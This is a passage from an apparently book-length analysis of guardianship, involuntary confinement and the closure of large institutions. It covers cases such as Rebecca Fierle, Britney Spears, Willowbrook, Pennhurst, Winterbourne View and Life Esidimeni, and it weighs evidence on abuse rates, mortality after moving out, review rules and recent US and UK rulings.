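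### Rebecca Fierle

Rebecca Fierle, a professional guardian in Florida, allegedly placed "do not resuscitate" orders on many clients without permission from their families or a court. One client, Steven Stryker, did not want the order, and his family and doctor also asked her to remove it, but Teaster and colleagues report that she allegedly refused. Stryker died of asphyxiation in 2019, and because of the order, staff did not try to save him.

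Under substituted judgment this should have been an easy case, since Stryker could say what he wanted. But Fierle had the legal authority, so the hospital followed her instruction over his. Prosecutors charged her with aggravated abuse and neglect of an elderly person. She pleaded not guilty, and her 2022 trial ended in a hung jury. In 2020 Florida had begun requiring guardians to get a court's approval before signing these orders.

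The Orange County comptroller found that she had also billed one hospital about $4 million for guardianship services over a decade, and she allegedly charged some clients for the same work. A hospital has good reason to pay for a guardian when it cannot discharge a patient who is unable to consent to a nursing home. The guardian then has good reason to agree to the move, because the hospital may hire her again. The Associated Press found hospitals using guardianship this way in 1987, after Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limited its coverage of long stays.

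### Britney Spears

In 2008 a California court put the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship after a public breakdown, with her father, Jamie Spears, in charge. The court found that she lacked the capacity to hire her own lawyer and appointed one for her. Over the next 13 years she released albums and performed about 250 shows in Las Vegas.

Liz Day, Samantha Stark and Joe Coscarelli reported in *The New York Times* in 2021 that Britney Spears had objected to her father's role as early as 2014. In 2016 she told a court investigator that the conservatorship had become "an oppressive and controlling tool against her". By then her estate was paying her father $16,000 a month, a share of the earnings from some of her shows, and his legal fees. Her court-appointed lawyer earned about $3 million over the life of the case.

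In June 2021 Britney Spears told the judge that her conservators would not let her marry or have a contraceptive device removed, and that she had not known she could ask the court to end the conservatorship. The court let her hire a lawyer of her choice in July. He got her father suspended as conservator in September, and the conservatorship ended in November. The outcome seems to have depended on who her lawyer was and how much attention the case was getting. Nobody has suggested that her mental health suddenly improved that summer, though it could have changed.

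Jamie Spears denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors never charged him over the conservatorship. His defenders say he took over an estate in serious trouble and left his daughter Britney with about $60 million. That may be a good argument for his first year as conservator. Someone can also perform brilliantly and still be unable to manage money, since capacity depends on the decision. But a person capable of working at that level could probably have made many of the decisions her conservators made for her, and nobody seems to have treated finding out which ones as urgent.

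Britney Spears took years to get out of her conservatorship, even with an enormous fortune and fans demonstrating outside the courthouse. Irene would probably find it harder, with only a few savings and a neighbour to help her.

### How common abuse is

Nobody knows how many guardians steal from or mistreat the people in their care. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tried twice to find out. GAO (2010) identified hundreds of allegations against guardians in 45 states and the District of Columbia over 20 years. In the 20 closed cases it examined, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. It could not say whether abuse was widespread, and GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) came to the same conclusion, because courts lacked figures on guardians, the people they served and cases of abuse.

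Marian Kornicki, who campaigns against guardianship abuse, thinks the GAO was too timid. In *Court-appointed guardianship abuse was found wherever the GAO looked* (2026), she emphasises that courts had not supervised the guardian at all in 12 of the 20 cases. Investigators also invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and succeeded in qualifying them as guardians in all four states where they tried. Kornicki points out that by choosing cases with a conviction or a finding of liability, the investigators missed the abuse that nobody had pursued.

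That criticism is fair, and it means the hundreds of allegations are probably a small part of the total, but it doesn't establish how common abuse is. Abuse was found in 45 states, so no state's safeguards can be assumed to work. But with more than a million cases, even a very low rate of abuse would produce victims in almost every state.

The Justice Department's study gathered what other evidence there was, and each piece has a serious gap:

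- In a 2014 survey of state courts, two-thirds of respondents said their court had acted against at least one guardian for serious misconduct in the past three years. The survey does not show how many guardians those courts supervised.
- Minnesota has professional auditors for conservators' accounts. Over three years, they marked 139 cases as a "concern of loss". Only one professional conservator was convicted of financial exploitation, but researchers using a broader definition, which included court-ordered repayments, found exploitation in 31 (22%). Those 139 were the most suspicious cases, so the rate among all conservators must be much lower.
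- Adult protective services in selected counties of six states confirmed abuse by 102 people with authority over an older adult's affairs. Ninety held a power of attorney and only five were guardians. Far more people hold powers of attorney, so this does not show that guardians are more honest.

The Minnesota figures are the most useful because they show how badly convictions measure the problem. The auditors' files pointed to 31 cases, but a count of convictions would have found only one. Many conservators are relatives, and prosecutors are reluctant to charge them.

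### Relatives and professionals

Most guardians are relatives, and many are unpaid, although the notorious cases involve strangers who charge fees. In the 1987 files, about three-quarters of guardians were family. Teaster and colleagues reviewed 114 appeal court cases from 2015 to 2021 that involved alleged misconduct in a guardianship. Most of the accused guardians were relatives, and three-quarters of the cases against guardians concerned money. In Virginia, protective services named 20 guardians in confirmed cases of mistreatment between 2019 and 2021. All 20 were relatives or friends, and 19 of the 20 cases were for neglect. Because relatives hold most guardianships, these counts do not show that they are worse guardians than professionals.

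Professional and family guardians have different temptations. A professional who charges by the hour gains from doing more than Irene needs. Disability Rights Nebraska (2024) reviewed county court files and found guardians regularly paying themselves thousands of dollars without itemising the work. Irene's daughter would gain by doing less, because she may inherit whatever she does not spend on home aides, though she could be devoted to her mother and never think about it. A court that looks only for excessive fees would not notice if she spent too little on care.

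Guardianship also stops abuse. If Irene keeps posting cheques to the lottery caller, a conservator can close the account, and a guardian can keep out a nephew who steals her pension. The main alternative, a power of attorney, usually has no court supervision, so abolishing guardianship would still leave opportunities for theft. A New York court commission wrote in 2005 that most appointments were uncontroversial, involved small estates and gave vulnerable people help they badly needed.

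Even if all of this were true of most guardianships, it would not show that a given person is better off with a guardian. Teaster and colleagues describe two national studies of public guardians, the officials who serve people with no suitable relative. The studies, published in 1981 and 2010, both found that guardians in most places had far too many clients and that too many of those clients were in institutions. Both concluded that having no guardian was better than having a poor one.

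### Monitoring the guardians

All states have rules for supervising guardians, but the rules often depend on reports that nobody checks. ElderLawAnswers describes a survey of judges, lawyers and guardians in which more than a third of respondents said that no one verified guardians' reports. When Texas sent specialists to review more than 55,000 cases, they found 5,261 in which the person under guardianship had died and the guardian had not told the judge. Forty per cent of the files lacked current reports. Thirty-four years before those results came out, the Associated Press had found missing or incomplete accounts in 48 per cent of files. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but they give little sign that the reforms made in between had solved the problem.

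Pennsylvania has gone further than most states. Since June 2024 it has required certification for guardians who serve several people, and its courts' electronic tracking system now flags any guardian who appears in another court case. Kornicki (2026), in *The Truth About Training*, reports that the system has flagged hundreds of guardians and that somebody reviews every alert. An alert is a weak sign of abuse, since a dispute with a landlord is enough to trigger one. But it reaches the court without the guardian having to report anything, so the system avoids the flaw that Parks exploited.

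On 2 December 2026 the state announced a training programme on guardianship abuse, to begin in 2027, with a contact point for protective services workers who are worried about a guardian. Kornicki objects that the state should have investigated the flagged guardians instead. The courts could both provide the training and investigate the guardians. Publishing how many alerts led to an audit, a repayment or a guardian's removal would cost very little and would show whether the system works.

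Illinois passed a law on private guardians after the *Chicago Tribune* examined thousands of court records and found that Chicago-area hospitals had filed 369 guardianship petitions for their own patients in 18 months. When a patient had money or property, the hospitals usually asked for one private company as guardian, which charged more than the county's public guardian. *The hospital called the court* (Kornicki, 2026) reports that the July 2026 law requires background checks, certification and independent audits for private guardians. The law is too recent to have shown results, and it does not address hospitals' reasons for filing petitions.

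California's experience suggests that licensing conservators does not reliably prevent abuse. In 2005 the *Los Angeles Times* reviewed more than 2,400 conservatorship cases and found professional conservators draining estates under superficial supervision. The state responded by creating a bureau to license them. *Broken trust* (Kornicki, 2026) summarises a review of the bureau's record this year by CalMatters, a California news organisation. One conservator in Ventura County had hired her husband as her clients' lawyer and his company to provide their care. In six cases between 2019 and 2025, the couple took in about $3 million, of which $2.7 million went to the care company. When the clients could no longer afford the care, she moved them to cheaper facilities and sold their homes, with the court's approval.

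## Large institutions, their scandals and their closure

For more than a century, courts, guardians and parents who wanted somebody kept safe usually sent that person to a large state institution. In 1955, a woman with Irene's symptoms could easily have entered a state mental hospital and stayed until she died.

The founders of these institutions intended them as refuges. Dorothea Dix, a Massachusetts schoolteacher, visited jails and poorhouses in the 1840s, found people with mental illness chained in unheated rooms, and persuaded legislatures to build hospitals for them. According to *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment*, those hospitals were overcrowded and underfunded by the middle of the twentieth century. Much the same thing happened across the country, so cruel employees can't be the whole explanation.

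Isolation was part of the trouble, because states often built institutions on cheap rural land, where few outsiders saw what went on. Residents depended on the same attendants for meals, clean clothes and permission to go outdoors, so complaining about them was risky. Complaints were also easy to dismiss. The sociologist Erving Goffman, who spent a year in the 1950s observing St Elizabeths Hospital in Washington, described in *Asylums* (1961) how staff could treat almost any protest as a symptom.

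Institutions had a financial incentive to overcrowd. An extra resident cost little more than food and a bed, whereas an extra attendant cost a salary. Counties could also save money by sending elderly people from their poorhouses to state-funded hospitals. Willowbrook State School in New York City had space for 4,000 people with intellectual and psychiatric disabilities but held more than 6,200 in 1969, according to *Forty Years After The Willowbrook Consent Decree* (2015), published by the National Council on Disability, a federal agency. If an institution that size has only enough staff for 4,000, each resident gets about 35% less of the staff's time.

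### *Wyatt v. Stickney*

The first big lawsuit over these conditions began as a labour dispute. In 1970 Alabama ran short of cigarette-tax revenue and laid off about 100 employees at Bryce Hospital in Tuscaloosa, which had about 5,000 patients. The workers sued, arguing that patients would lose treatment, and added Ricky Wyatt, a teenage patient whose aunt worked there, as a plaintiff.

Judge Frank Johnson was more interested in the patients than in staff jobs. In 1971 he ruled that a state could not confine people on the "altruistic theory" that it was treating them and then fail to treat them. Alabama was spending less than 50 cents a day on each patient's food. The case grew to include Partlow, the state's institution for people with intellectual disabilities, where residents did work that employees should have done. One resident died after a fellow resident who was washing him hosed him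 with scalding water.

In 1972, in a case that lasted 33 years, Johnson set minimum standards for staffing, space, diet and much else. Judd (1975) notes in *New York State Ass'n for Retard. Ch., Inc. v. Carey* that there were 49 for Partlow alone. An appeals court upheld the standards in 1974. Their detail made them easier for outsiders to check, since an inspector can count nurses but can't easily measure whether treatment is "adequate". But a state can also meet a staffing ratio by discharging residents instead of hiring attendants, and Alabama did a good deal of this.

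### Willowbrook

Bruce Ennis, a New York civil liberties lawyer, decided to sue Willowbrook after seeing Partlow. The ACLU's *Cleaning Up the Snake Pit* explains why hardly anyone had sued such places before. Parents or guardians had usually requested or agreed to the admission, so the law treated residents as voluntary, and lawyers assumed they had no grounds to complain about conditions. North Carolina still uses this legal fiction when a guardian signs someone into a psychiatric hospital.

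Senator Robert Kennedy visited Willowbrook in 1965 and publicly called it a snake pit. The *Staten Island Advance* later ran articles and photographs, which coincided with protests by parents, according to the College of Staten Island. In early 1972 two Willowbrook doctors, William Bronston and Michael Wilkins, brought in the television reporter Geraldo Rivera, who filmed naked children lying in their own excrement. Wilkins told him that attendants had about three minutes to feed each child, and that children fed this fast could die of pneumonia.

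Ennis and other lawyers sued that March. Parents testified that their children had lost an eye, teeth and part of an ear. The state's own expert described Willowbrook as "based on the wrong concept in the wrong place with the wrong plan", and Judd, the federal judge, quoted that description at the start of his 1973 opinion. Judd declined to recognise a right to treatment but found a constitutional right to protection from harm, which covered voluntary residents too.

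In the 1975 Willowbrook consent judgment, a settlement the court could enforce, the parties accepted that an institution harms people if it makes them lose abilities or prevents them from developing. New York agreed to create homes in the community, reduce Willowbrook to 250 beds or fewer within six years, and let an independent panel monitor progress. No one spoke against the plan at the public hearing.

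The state missed the six-year deadline, the plaintiffs went back to court, and Willowbrook closed in 1987. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *NYSARC & Parisi v. Carey* includes a settlement order from October 2024. Conditions improved little in the seven years between Kennedy's visit and Rivera's film, so exposure alone was evidently not enough. After 1972 the residents also had lawyers and a judge who kept control of the case.

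### Pennhurst

Pennsylvania's Pennhurst State School, near Philadelphia, went through a similar sequence, with a television exposé in 1968 and a lawsuit in 1974. Judge Raymond Broderick's 1977 opinion records 833 minor and 25 major injuries in one month, among about 1,200 residents. Terri Lee Halderman, the lead plaintiff, could say a few words when she entered at 12. Over the next eleven years she stopped speaking and suffered a broken jaw and other fractures.

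Johnson had tried to improve Alabama's institutions, but Broderick concluded that Pennhurst could not be fixed because residents' separation from everyone else was part of the harm. He ordered the state to find every resident a home in the community. The US Supreme Court twice reversed rulings in the case, over the reach of a federal statute and the power of federal courts to enforce state law, but it did not find that conditions were acceptable. The parties settled in 1984, and Pennhurst closed in 1987.

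### Winterbourne View

Size, age and poverty do not fully explain abuse in institutions, because it has also happened in small, modern, well-funded ones. Winterbourne View was a private hospital near Bristol, England, for people with learning disabilities and autism. It opened in 2006, had 24 beds and charged an average of £3,500 a week per patient. In May 2011 the BBC broadcast an undercover reporter's footage of staff slapping patients, pinning them under chairs and drenching one of them with cold water.

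A senior nurse, Terry Bryan, had already complained to managers and to the national regulator, which did not act. Margaret Flynn's official 2012 review found that staff had recorded 379 physical restraints during 2010 and that the local council had received 40 safeguarding alerts since 2008. The council handled the alerts one by one, as Las Vegas judges had done with April Parks's invoices, so nobody saw the pattern. Eleven employees pleaded guilty to abuse or neglect, and six went to prison.

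The hospital had plenty of money, but outsiders rarely saw what happened on its wards. Managers kept relatives away from the bedrooms, and many patients were far from home. Charging by the week gave the hospital a reason to prolong stays, as daily payment does in American hospitals. Patients had come for assessment and treatment, but their average stay was about 19 months.

### Why American hospitals emptied

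The number of patients in American state mental hospitals peaked in 1955.

| Year | State mental hospitals |
|---|---|
| 1955 | 559,000 patients |
| 1965 | 475,000 patients |
| 1975 | 193,000 patients |
| 2023 | About 36,000 beds |

Allowing for population growth, state psychiatric hospitals have shrunk by about 97%, from roughly 340 patients per 100,000 Americans to 11 beds. Patients sent by criminal courts now fill about half of those beds, leaving even less room for civil patients, which is one reason for current calls to reopen long-term beds. Willowbrook and Pennhurst belonged to a separate system for people with intellectual disabilities, which peaked at about 195,000 residents in 1967 and has also largely closed.

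Chlorpromazine, the first effective antipsychotic drug, reached American hospitals in 1954 and may have helped start the decline in patient numbers. But those numbers fell by less than 2% a year in the first decade and by more than 8% a year in the second, which suggests that something else mattered more.

In 1965 Congress created Medicaid, which shared the cost of nursing homes with the states but would not pay for adults under 65 in mental hospitals. A state could now save money by moving an elderly patient into a nursing home, the reverse of the old incentive for counties. Federal disability payments later helped younger patients live outside hospitals.

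Law and public opinion contributed too. Judges began to ask whether something less restrictive than a hospital would be enough, first in *Lake v. Cameron* in 1966, and states narrowed their commitment criteria. But the decline had begun more than a decade before California's law strictly limiting commitment took effect in 1969. A 1963 federal law was supposed to replace the hospitals with community mental health centres, but the government funded only about half the planned number.

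### What happened to the people who left

Broderick's order gave researchers an unusual chance to follow an institution's entire population. *The Pennhurst Longitudinal Study* (Conroy and Bradley, 1985) reported on more than 1,150 people who were living there in 1978. For five years, teams assessed what residents could do for themselves, visited their homes, surveyed their families and compared costs.

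In one part of the work, the researchers matched 70 people who had left the institution with 70 similar people who had stayed. Those who left became significantly better at everyday tasks, while those who stayed hardly changed. Most families opposed the moves beforehand, and most supported them afterwards. Community care also cost somewhat less in total, though partly because its staff earned lower wages. Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups, and a group-home worker may rate a resident more generously than a ward attendant would. The families' change of mind is harder to dismiss, since they had expected the moves to go badly.

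In London, the Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS), led by the psychiatrist Julian Leff, followed long-stay patients as Friern and Claybury hospitals closed. Noam Trieman, Leff and Gyles Glover reported on 670 of them in the *BMJ* in 1999. Of the 523 who were alive and could be traced after five years, 90% were living in the community. A third of all the patients had returned to hospital at least once. Crime and homelessness were rare, and death rates were similar to those in other psychiatric populations. The patients' symptoms had changed little, but they had more freedom and more friends.

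Both studies describe closures that were funded. A federal judge supervised the one in Pennsylvania, and most of the London patients moved into staffed homes. Neither study followed people who became ill after the closure, such as those who developed schizophrenia, who would once have been admitted but were not part of any resettlement.

### The dispute over survival

Research in California suggested that leaving an institution could be dangerous. David Strauss and Theodore Kastner (1996) compared deaths among people with intellectual disabilities in institutions and in the community between 1980 and 1992. The community had a lower death rate, but the frailest people tended to stay in institutions. After adjusting for age, mobility, ability to eat unaided and similar factors, Strauss and Kastner estimated that the odds of dying were 72% higher in the community.

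Strauss, Robert Shavelle and colleagues (1998) then followed 1,878 people who moved out of California's institutions between 1993 and 1996. Forty-five died, 51% more than the researchers expected if the same people had stayed. That implies about 30 expected deaths and an excess of about 15, or 0.8% of those who moved. With so few deaths, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 100%. People who moved later in the period had a higher risk than those who moved earlier, even after adjustment.

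Critics doubted that California's records captured everything that makes a person frail, and a small unrecorded difference could account for 15 deaths. Results from other states also looked different from California's. James Conroy and Miriam Adler (1998) found no rise in mortality among former Pennhurst residents. Paul Lerman and colleagues (2003) compared people who had left New Jersey institutions with a matched group who had stayed, and found no significant difference in deaths.

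These objections weaken the Californian finding but do not refute it. Administrators usually move healthier people first, which would tend to hide an extra risk in the community. The New Jersey groups were also too small to rule out an increase of 50%. An extra risk is plausible because an institution has nurses on site at night, whereas a worker in a group home may not recognise the early signs of pneumonia in somebody who cannot speak.

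Perhaps the results differ because the moves were handled differently. Pennhurst's residents were closely supervised when they left and had case managers. California had agreed in a 1994 settlement to move about 2,000 people within five years. The higher risk among those who moved later is consistent with a rushed programme, but also with the frailest residents moving last. When California closed another institution, Agnews, in 2009, it set up small homes with nurses on duty around the clock, which would make sense under either explanation.

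If the Californian estimate is right, moving out raised a person's risk of death over the study period by a little under one percentage point, in return for a more ordinary life. Many people would accept that risk for themselves, but most of those who moved could not weigh it, so somebody else accepted it for them.

### Life Esidimeni

In 2015 the health department of Gauteng, South Africa's richest province, ended its contract with Life Esidimeni, a private company that ran long-term psychiatric hospitals. Officials said they needed to save money and that national policy favoured community care. The province had been paying the company about 320 rand a day per patient, and it offered 112 rand to the charities that took over.

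According to Medical Brief, more than 1,400 patients went to ill-equipped and unlicensed organisations, mostly within a few months in 2016, and at least 144 of them, about one in ten, died. SECTION27 (2024), a public-interest law centre that represented 44 of the dead at the inquest, puts the total at 141. It reports that many of those 44 were emaciated and dehydrated and had bed sores. These are signs of weeks of neglect rather than of patients already close to death.

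Relatives and professional bodies had warned the department and taken it to court before most of the moves. Officials went ahead, in some cases without telling families where their relatives had gone. They used the same language as the reformers who closed Pennhurst, but the Pennhurst teams had planned a placement for each person, while the Gauteng department had to find more than a thousand beds by a deadline it had set itself.

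*The Life Esidimeni Inquest* (Teffo, 2024) found in July 2024 that the province's former health minister, Qedani Mahlangu, and its former head of mental health, Makgabo Manamela, had negligently caused nine of the deaths. Prosecutors announced in April 2026, almost ten years after the moves, that they would bring charges.

### Did prisons replace hospitals?

The dates don't fit well with the common belief that patients moved from American state hospitals to prisons. Between 1965 and 1975, state hospitals lost about 280,000 patients, while the prison population rose by only about 30,000. The prison boom came later and consisted mainly of young men, whereas many of the hospital patients had been elderly and about half had been women.

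Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll attributed 4 to 7% of the growth in imprisonment between 1980 and 2000 to deinstitutionalization, with the clearest effect among white men. Prisons added more than a million people in those years, so the estimate amounts to roughly 40,000 to 75,000 prisoners who would once have been in hospital. State hospitals shrank by fewer than 100,000 patients over the same period. Hospital closures therefore account for only a small share of the prison boom, but prison may have been a likely alternative for a man who would once have been a patient.

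*The Pendulum Swings* argues that Raphael and Stoll's estimate is too low because it leaves out jails, where an estimated 64% of detainees have a mental illness. The omission matters because jails hold many people arrested for minor offences. But the 64% comes from a survey that counted anyone with recent symptoms or a history of mental health problems, and being locked up can cause symptoms. Using clinical interviews, Henry Steadman and colleagues (2009) found serious mental illness in about 15% of men and 31% of women in jail. Even these much lower rates amount to a large group of people whom Raphael and Stoll did not count.

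### *Olmstead* and its present standing

Lois Curtis and Elaine Wilson had intellectual disabilities and psychiatric diagnoses. Georgia kept them in a psychiatric hospital after the professionals treating them concluded that they could live in the community. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that "unjustified institutional isolation" is a form of discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA).

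Four justices also set out when a state must offer care in the community:

1. The state's own professionals think it appropriate.
2. The person does not oppose it.
3. The state can reasonably provide it, given its resources and the needs of others with mental disabilities.

Justice Kennedy agreed with the result but worried that states might push people out of proper care to avoid lawsuits. Seventeen years later, events in Gauteng showed how harmful such removals could be, although officials there were trying to save money rather than avoid lawsuits.

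*Olmstead* became the main legal tool for moving people out of American institutions. Federal lawyers used it to obtain agreements or court orders in nearly a dozen states. But on 18 June 2026, the Justice Department's *Application of the Rehabilitation Act and Americans with Disabilities Act* (2026) concluded that neither statute requires states to treat people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs. The department reads *Olmstead* as forbidding only "unjustified" isolation and as leaving open which justifications count, because the three-part test had four votes, one short of a majority.

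The department is right that the test lacked a majority. Justice Stevens, who supplied the fifth vote for the main holding, did not endorse the test because he would have upheld the lower court's ruling, which gave states less room to use cost as a defense. It is therefore odd to treat his separate opinion as a reason to demand less of states. The department's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts.

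Texas and other states were already suing over a 2024 federal rule that spelled out the duty to integrate under the Rehabilitation Act. The federal government stopped defending the rule and sided with the states, and on 23 September 2026 a judge struck down its integration requirements nationwide. Hess (2026), in *AAPD Statement on Ruling Vacating Community Integration Provisions in 2024 Section 504*, stresses that the ADA, the Rehabilitation Act and *Olmstead* remain in force, and that the judge did not find the right to community integration unconstitutional.

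Someone in Lois Curtis's position can therefore still sue, but probably without help from the Justice Department. The Bazelon Center's *Statement for States* (2026) reproduces a declaration in which several states promise to keep serving people in their own homes. Medicaid pays for many of those services, and NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) reports that states are under heavy federal pressure to cut their Medicaid spending.

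## How long restrictions last and who is released

Some of the restrictions described so far last five days, and others last until death. Illness explains part of the difference, since dementia does not get better. But legislatures also affect how long people stay restricted by deciding whether an order expires, how often somebody must review it, and who has to prove what at the review.

### Expiry dates, reviews and the burden of proof

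A restriction with an expiry date lapses if nobody renews it. Irene's 20-day commitment in Pennsylvania ends unless the hospital asks for another, but her guardianship continues even if everyone forgets about it. Courts do lose track of guardianships, and those in Texas had thousands of files on people who had already died.

How much a yearly review protects people depends on how often reviewers release them. If a panel reviews each person once a year and releases 5% of them each time, the average stay is 1/0.05, or 20 years. The share still held after n reviews is 0.95ⁿ, so 60% remain after ten years and 36% after 20.

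| Chance of release at each yearly review | Average stay | Still held after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 82% |
| 5% | 20 years | 60% |
| 20% | 5 years | 11% |
| 50% | 2 years | 0.1% |

With four reviews a year and a 5% chance of release at each, the average stay would fall to five years, but only if each review were independent of the earlier ones. A panel that reads the same file in April as in January will probably make the same decision. The chance of release also varies from person to person. If half have a 10% chance each year and the other half have none, the panel still releases 5% in the first year, but 67% remain after ten years, and about three-quarters of those will never be released.

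The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 50% chance that a man is still dangerous, and treats "clear and convincing" as 75% certainty. He is released if the state has to prove that he is dangerous, but if he has to prove that he is safe, he stays confined, even if the panel puts the chance of danger at only 30%.

American courts allow states to make some detained people prove that they qualify for release. Michael Jones tried to steal a jacket in Washington, DC, an offence with a maximum sentence of one year, and a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the hospital could keep him beyond that year, until he proved that he was no longer ill or no longer dangerous. The Court limited this power in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), holding that a state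 may not keep a man who has recovered from his mental illness merely because he cannot prove that he is harmless.

### Getting rights back after guardianship

A court can end a guardianship if the person has regained the ability to make decisions, if they now have enough help to manage without a guardian, or if new evidence shows that they never met the legal test. *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018) reports that this rarely happens. An American Bar Association study found only 275 terminations in four states over three years, or about 23 per state per year.

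The true restoration rate is unknown because courts cannot say how many guardianships are open. If the national estimate of 1.3 million is right and those four states were of average size, courts there restored rights in roughly one guardianship in a thousand each year. The count may have missed some cases, but even if it missed nine out of ten, the rate would be about 1% a year.

For Irene, a rate near zero might be correct. It is harder to defend for people with brain injuries or psychosis, who sometimes recover, and for young adults who learn to manage. Wood and Pogach describe a woman in her mid-thirties in Washington, DC, who had a medical crisis and could not consent to life-saving care, so a relative became her guardian. She survived and went to a nursing home. She wanted to leave and seemed able to live in the community, but her guardian would not help plan the move. The emergency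 had passed, but the order had no expiry date. She got her rights back after Pogach, then a lawyer at a disability rights organisation, took her case.

Most people under guardianship never ask a court to end it. Some do not know that they can, as Britney Spears said of herself. When Wood and Pogach wrote, only 12 states guaranteed a court-appointed lawyer to someone seeking to end a guardianship, and few people under guardianship can pay for one. Lawyers hesitate to take these cases because hiring a lawyer is a contract, and a court has declared the client unable to make one. The guardian may oppose the petition out of sincere worry or to keep the fees, and can usually use the person's own money to fight it.

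The rules of proof also discourage people from trying to end a guardianship. Eight states required clear and convincing evidence that it should end, and seven required a preponderance of the evidence. Two followed a model law under which the person only needs evidence for a plausible case, and whoever wants the guardianship to continue must then prove that it is still necessary. The Pennsylvania rule that applied in Irene's case is at least as favorable to the person under guardianship.

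A person under a full order also has difficulty collecting evidence of ability. A man whose guardian pays every bill cannot show a judge three years of bills paid on time, and if his life is going well, the guardian can take the credit. Professional standards require guardians to seek an end to the order when the person regains capacity or wants to challenge it, and Hurme notes that Arkansas now gives people a right to a guardianship whose goal is its own termination. Both rules depend on the guardian to act, so a court that wanted more restorations would do better to schedule a hearing itself.

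### Why reviewers keep people

One of the doctors who examined Terry Foucha said he would not feel comfortable certifying that Foucha would be no danger to anyone. Few honest doctors could certify that about any patient. Reviewers, like the doctors who order emergency holds, are more likely to be blamed for wrongly releasing someone than for wrongly confining them, since only a wrongful release is likely to make the news.

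The earlier threshold formula shows how strong this pressure could be. A reviewer who believes that a wrongful release is three times as bad as a wrongful confinement should keep confining people whose chance of doing harm exceeds 25%. Now suppose she gives full weight to wrongful releases but only a tenth of the proper weight to wrongful confinements, because nobody will ever tell her about them. Her threshold drops to about 3%, and this can happen even if she isn't selfish or aware of the bias.

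People are sometimes blamed for release decisions they did not make. In December 2017 the Parole Board for England and Wales decided to release John Worboys, a taxi driver convicted of drugging and assaulting passengers. After a public outcry and a successful court challenge by two of his victims, the justice secretary pushed out the board's chair, Nick Hardwick, who had not sat on the panel. The criticism had some basis, since the court found real faults in how the panel had reached its decision. But a minister would probably not have dismissed anyone if the board had instead kept a harmless man in prison for an extra five years.

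Reviewers also disagree about who is ready for release. In Hawaii, three clinicians separately examine each person found not guilty by reason of insanity. Neil Gowensmith and colleagues found that all three agreed on whether the person was ready for release in only about half of cases. When clinicians disagree that often, it is much safer for an evaluator to recommend continued confinement.

David Rosenhan's often-cited "On Being Sane in Insane Places" (*Science*, 1973) reported that eight healthy people got into 12 psychiatric hospitals by claiming to hear voices that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". They then behaved normally, but the hospitals kept them for an average of 19 days. Staff supposedly treated even their note-taking as a symptom.

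Rosenhan's study should no longer count as evidence, given what the journalist Susannah Cahalan found when she investigated it for *The Great Pretender* (2019). Rosenhan's hospital records show that he described far worse symptoms than he reported in *Science*, including suicidal thoughts. Cahalan could identify only two other participants. One, Harry Lando, had found his hospital helpful, and Rosenhan left him out of the results. She could find no trace of the other six and suspected that Rosenhan had invented at least some of them. Staff may well misread ordinary behaviour in people with a diagnosis, but the release of Baxstrom's fellow patients, which researchers documented, is much better evidence of needless confinement.

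### The Bournewood case

England introduced expiring orders for people who lack capacity after a case in which a hospital held a man without any order. HL, an autistic man who could not speak, had lived in Bournewood Hospital in Surrey for about 30 years before moving in with paid carers, Mr and Mrs E. In July 1997 he became agitated at a day centre. Staff sedated him and took him back to Bournewood, where doctors admitted him as an "informal" patient because he did not resist. They kept his carers from visiting, partly in case he tried to go home with them. He stayed for about five months.

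The House of Lords ruled in 1998 that the hospital had acted lawfully in keeping HL. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *HL v. United Kingdom* (2004). It found that the hospital had complete control over his care and movements and would have stopped him leaving, and that he had no procedure for challenging his confinement. HL had the same legal problem as Willowbrook's residents, because the law had treated them all as voluntary.

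Parliament responded with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which began in 2009. If a care home or hospital needs to deprive someone of their liberty, it applies to the local council. The council arranges six assessments, including one of the person's capacity and one of whether the confinement is in their best interests. An authorisation lasts no more than a year, after which the home or hospital must apply again. The person gets a representative and can challenge the confinement in court, with free legal help whatever their means.

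On paper, this is a better design than American guardianship because someone from outside must reassess the resident every year, and the authority to confine expires if nobody does.

### *Cheshire West* and the queue

The safeguards applied only to a "deprivation of liberty", which Parliament had not defined. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court set out a test in *Cheshire West*. Someone who lacked capacity to agree to their living arrangements was deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, whether or not they were happy. One of the people in the case, MIG, lived with a foster mother she loved and had never tried to leave. Lady Hale reasoned that "a gilded cage is still a cage" and found that MIG had been deprived of her liberty.

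Councils had been receiving about 13,000 applications a year. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025* (2026), they received 195,840 in the year to March 2016 and 364,900 in the year to March 2025. At the end of that year, 118,850 applications were unfinished. An application took 126 days on average, and councils met the 21-day legal limit in 21% of standard cases.

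Councils closed half of the applications that year without assessing anyone. In many such cases, the person has died or moved before an assessor arrives. When councils did carry out the full set of assessments, they approved 97.5% of applications. As with the Massachusetts judges, we can't tell from that figure whether homes apply carefully or assessors approve too readily. Either way, a review that comes four months late and nearly always ends in approval protects people less than the system's design suggests.

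In 2019 Parliament passed the Liberty Protection Safeguards, a simpler replacement for the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, but no government has brought them into force. Ministers shelved them in 2023 and said in October 2025 that they would hold a new consultation. An article on Mondaq linked the renewed interest to a Northern Ireland case that was about to change the law anyway.

### The 2026 ruling

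On 2 June 2026, seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) lists six errors in the earlier decision. The most important correction for residents is that a person who lacks the legal capacity to choose where to live can still give "valid consent" to being confined there, if they have a basic awareness of their situation and can show whether they are happy with it.

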